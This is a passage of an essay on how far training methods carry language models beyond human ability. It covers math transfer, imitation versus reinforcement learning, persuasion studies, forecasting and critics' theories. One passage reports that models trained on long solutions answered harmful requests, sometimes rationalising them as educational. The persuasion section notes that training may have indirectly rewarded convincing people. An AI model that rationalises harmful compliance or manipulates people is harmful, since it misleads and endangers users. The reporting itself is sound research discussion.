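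Cheng and colleagues explain such mixed results by separating the choice of a method from its execution. In the idealised version of their theory, training on mathematics removes the methods that were less useful on similar training problems and leaves the rest in their old proportions. Suppose a base model uses method A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50% on a new task, and training removes only C. The model now uses A 40% of the time and B 60%. If only A works on the new task, the success rate doubles from 20% to 40%. If A and C both work, it falls from 70% to 40%. The same training can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the new task needs the methods that training on mathematics rewards.

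Transfer can also widen the range of problems a model solves. After training on mathematics, Qwen's single-attempt score on BoxNet, a puzzle the training had not covered, rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share it solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics itself. The BoxNet result fits the earlier evidence that training adds most where the starting model has had little practice.

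### Whether imitation had a fair trial

Two groups have argued that the contrast between reinforcement learning and imitation comes partly from how researchers set up the comparison. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 20,480 mathematical solutions. After one pass through the data, they saw the usual weak transfer. As they continued for eight passes, scores on several other tasks dipped, recovered and then rose above the base model's. Programming went from 37.5% to 55.1% and GPQA Diamond from 44.1% to 63.3%.

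Solutions containing little mathematics also helped. Ren and colleagues used solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and these raised the GPQA Diamond score to 53.0%. They suggest that the transferable part is the procedure of trying something, checking it and backtracking. Weaker models copied the length of the solutions but benefited little. The long solutions also made models more likely to answer harmful requests, sometimes after generating a chain of thought that justified the request as educational.

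The other problem is the amount of data, since the imitating model often sees only one solution per problem. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the reinforcement learning run used eight attempts per problem. An imitating model given the same total number of written attempts, about 138,000, did as well on general reasoning tests as the model trained with reinforcement learning. About 98,000 of those attempts had wrong final answers, but including them helped, perhaps because many of their intermediate steps were sound. Hou and colleagues think the improvement came mainly from larger sets covering more of the rare solution methods.

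The best mixture even beat reinforcement learning, but 90% of it came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's distillation of R1 likewise relied on reinforcement learning to produce the model it imitated.

### Whether checked answers teach conversation

Most of these tests still have right answers. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Where and What to Reward?* whether the gains extend to open conversation. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 prompts at a time and varied both the prompts and the reward. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks, and Arena-Hard tests open conversation in a similar way to AlpacaEval 2.

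| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Questions from many subjects, checked answers | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Conversation, learned reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics with checked answers made the model much better at conversation than the base model, but training on conversation with a reward model improved it much more. Adding more checkable questions did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

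More surprisingly, the model trained on conversation nearly matched the others in mathematics and programming, although it never saw a reference answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned something about correctness from human preferences. In such small experiments, part of the benefit may therefore come from almost any sensible reinforcement learning. Checking answers mattered more on the hardest problems. Over three years of the AIME, the model trained on checked mathematics averaged 14.3% and the one trained on conversation 11.7%.

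These judges are also models, and they may rate the same kinds of answers highly as the reward model does. The difference remained after an adjustment for length and formatting on Arena-Hard, where the two models scored 77.0% and 62.8%, so longer and neater answers do not fully explain it.

All of these studies compare a trained model with the same model before training. They can show that ability spreads, but testing the imitation ceiling requires comparing models with skilled people in each field. AI systems now match or beat experts in text-based persuasion and on ordinary forecasting questions. In software and research, the result depends on the part of the job, and in literary writing and advice, the measurements are too poor to tell.

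### Persuasion

No program can tell from an argument whether it will change someone's mind, but the change can be measured afterward. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had them chat in writing with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then asked them to rate it again. From the change in rating, they subtracted the change that followed a chat on a neutral subject.

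The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies themselves, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. They moved their listeners by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved theirs by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters, and none of the 318 estimates for individual people in the first two studies was above the AI average.

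The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. In estimates that treat each study separately, the gap shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

The AI system normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Limiting it to roughly the debaters' length and speed reduced its advantage over the coached debaters to 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, that number predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

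AI systems have surpassed the best available humans at persuading strangers in a written chat. But when its messages were of human length, the AI system argued only about as well, message for message, as a coached champion. A model that had learned good argument by imitation and could produce it many times faster than a person might get the same result. It would break the output version of the ceiling for whole conversations without having any insight into persuasion that a human expert lacks.

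The advantage was also large when listeners had to act. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people £1 and asked them, after a conversation, how much they would donate to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. After four and a half months, neither the AI systems nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations. The participants had also agreed to take part in online studies, and many of them chatted for a quarter of an hour, which few voters would do with a campaign's chatbot.

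The researchers used general commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and told them to persuade by giving information. Nobody outside those companies knows which part of the training made the models persuasive. Developers commonly train such models on human preferences, and people may prefer answers that convince them, so training might have rewarded persuasion indirectly. Whatever the cause, the lack of an answer key in a field doesn't mean that models there are limited to human performance.

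### Forecasting

Forecasts can be checked against what happened, but only after the outcome is known. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting contests, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also took second and fifth place, and people came third and fourth.

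One cup is weak evidence, because luck decides much of a contest among hundreds of entrants over a single season. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench is a better test because it keeps adding new questions. In July, the institute found AI systems about level with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. An earlier study had found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), published in Telling the Future by a forecaster who works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, cautiously describes the parity as a lack of any statistically detectable difference. It compares the tournament successes more to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests.

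The systems' trading profits add little evidence of forecasting ability. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, but that was the sixth-best return in the market's history, and with enough traders, a few could do that well by luck. FutureSearch, another company, had gained 6% since June on a portfolio of $100,000, which is closer to what an outsider should expect.

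Most of these forecasters are general language models inside a program that organises their research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial in which FutureSearch's system was asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%. The answer looks sensible, but nobody can score it until 2040, and even then one outcome will be weak evidence about whether 7% was right.

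Here too, much of the models' advantage is in the amount of work they can do. The forecaster at Preseen says a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, the company's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board. He still thinks the models' judgement is generally worse than people's, but he now thinks judgement matters less than he once believed, because people often rely on it when proper analysis would take too long.

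Developers can also let a system practise on past events, much as Chandak and colleagues trained theirs, and change its instructions between runs. A person cannot practise this way on an election whose winner they already know. Changing the instructions in response to results is a form of learning from outcomes, even if the model's parameters stay the same.

The systems are weaker on the questions that matter most for decisions. These are *conditional* forecasts, such as how crime would differ if a city cut its police budget rather than keeping it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. Only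 one of the two options is ever carried out, so it is hard to tell how well either people or AI systems answer these questions.

### Software and research

AI models now do extremely well against people under contest rules, but working programmers and researchers also have to decide what is worth doing. Results on that kind of work are mixed. OpenAI's agents had uneven success rates, and models designed useless evaluations for METR.

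Models get better results in research when a person directs them. Ernest Ryu, a former mathematics professor who now works at OpenAI, had spent more than 40 hours on a 42-year-old optimisation problem without solving it. With ChatGPT he solved it in 12 hours over three evenings, as he recounts in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*. Ryu caught the model's errors and steered it towards promising ideas, so the case shows how much a model can speed up an expert but gives little evidence about whether it could have chosen the direction itself. He and his colleague Sébastien Bubeck warn that long AI-written proofs posted by people without mathematical training are usually wrong. In these cases, the model produces candidates easily, and the harder part is knowing which to pursue.

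Tests can score parts of research, such as whether code runs. The choice of a research question is much harder to score, because the question's value may take years to appear and may depend on what other researchers do. Laboratories publish little about whether or how they train for that kind of judgement.

### Writing and advice

*R2-Write* (2026) used two writing benchmarks to compare reasoning models with versions that answer without a long chain of thought. Reasoning helped, but much less than it did on mathematics problems. These results don't show how the models compare with human writers.

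Ranking models against human writers would require readers who do not know which texts a model wrote, and the result would depend on who those readers are and how much they read. A general reader and an editor may want different things from the same story. A page that impresses both may be written in a style that becomes tiresome over 300 pages, or when a million other people are publishing in it.

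Advice is even harder to evaluate, because its consequences may take years to appear. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores in Yin and colleagues' study measure only how good an answer seems to a judge reading it. A high score could mean that the advice is better than a good professional's, or only that it is more agreeable. Poor measurement leaves developers without a clear target to train on, but it is not evidence of a ceiling.

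### Rival accounts of what is missing

People who agree on most of these results disagree about why ability is so uneven. Silver and Sutton attribute it to today's models learning mainly from text and short exchanges. They want systems that act in the world over long periods and learn from the consequences. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

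Forecasting is close to a direct test of that last claim, and the results count against it, because systems built on language models predict ordinary events about as well as the best people. The results fit the broader account better. Developers improve these systems by comparing their forecasts with real outcomes, and the systems are weakest on conditional questions, where no one can observe the outcome of the untried option. An agent that could try many policies and observe the results would have those outcomes to learn from. Persuasion is harder for Silver and Sutton to explain, because no published evidence suggests that the models learned from watching listeners change their minds. The models may have learned enough from text alone.

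Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models have the wrong architecture. In his view, predicting one word after another does not give a system a good model of the physical world. He proposes systems that learn such a model largely from video and other sensory data, predict in abstract terms, and plan by predicting the results of their actions.

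The fields above can't test LeCun's main claim, since they all take place in text and none requires a machine to handle objects. Written planning problems show no sign of a fixed barrier, because mathematics training alone raised Qwen's score on the planning test from 54.3% to 66.1% in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, although Gemma's fell from 69.3% to 65.0%. His account also doesn't easily explain why much the same kind of network beats champion debaters but gains little from extra reasoning when it writes fiction. An architecture that was wrong for language-based work in general would not obviously produce that pattern. He may still be right about robots and laboratory work, and text may simply be where these models do best.

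Karpathy's explanation, which is close to Wei's verifier's law, is that models gain ability where their work can be checked. Elsewhere, they depend on imitation and on whatever carries over from checkable tasks. This explanation fits more of the evidence than either of the other criticisms. It accounts for the smaller benefit of reasoning in creative writing and for the difference between how well models do in contests and how well they choose research questions. It also accounts for Yin and colleagues' finding that conversation stopped improving when models were trained on checked answers.

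Persuasion does not refute Karpathy's rule, though it is the obvious difficulty. A change in a listener's rating is measurable, so a developer could use it as a reward, but there is no evidence that any of the companies did. The experiment with slower messages suggests a simpler explanation, that imitation and general training raised the models' arguments to expert quality and speed then made the models more persuasive than experts. If so, Karpathy's rule describes where models gain more *skill* than people, and speed can help them outperform people in other fields as well. Yin and colleagues' results also qualify the rule. A learned reward model improved mathematics nearly as much as an automatic check did, so at this small scale the check was not necessary even for checkable skills.

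The laboratories mostly think their current methods are enough to extend ability beyond mathematics and code. Bubeck says OpenAI's training methods are not specific to mathematics, so progress in other sciences should follow. He values mathematics because a long proof fails if any step is wrong, which forces a model to find and repair its own errors. He hopes models will learn to do the same in biology and materials science, and compares this with students who learn mathematics to think logically and never write a proof afterwards.

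The Countdown experiment supports Bubeck to a surprising degree, since solutions to an arithmetic game improved a model's answers to graduate science questions. But Cheng and colleagues found losses as well as gains, and the losses depended on the base model in a way nobody could have predicted from the mathematics scores. Broader training on checkable questions also did little to improve conversation. A laboratory could reasonably reply that it also uses reward models, and that all of these experiments involved small models and little training by its own standards. Materials science would be a fair test of Bubeck's expectation, because an experiment can show whether a proposed compound has the promised properties, and a chemist could judge the result without seeing the model's mathematics scores.
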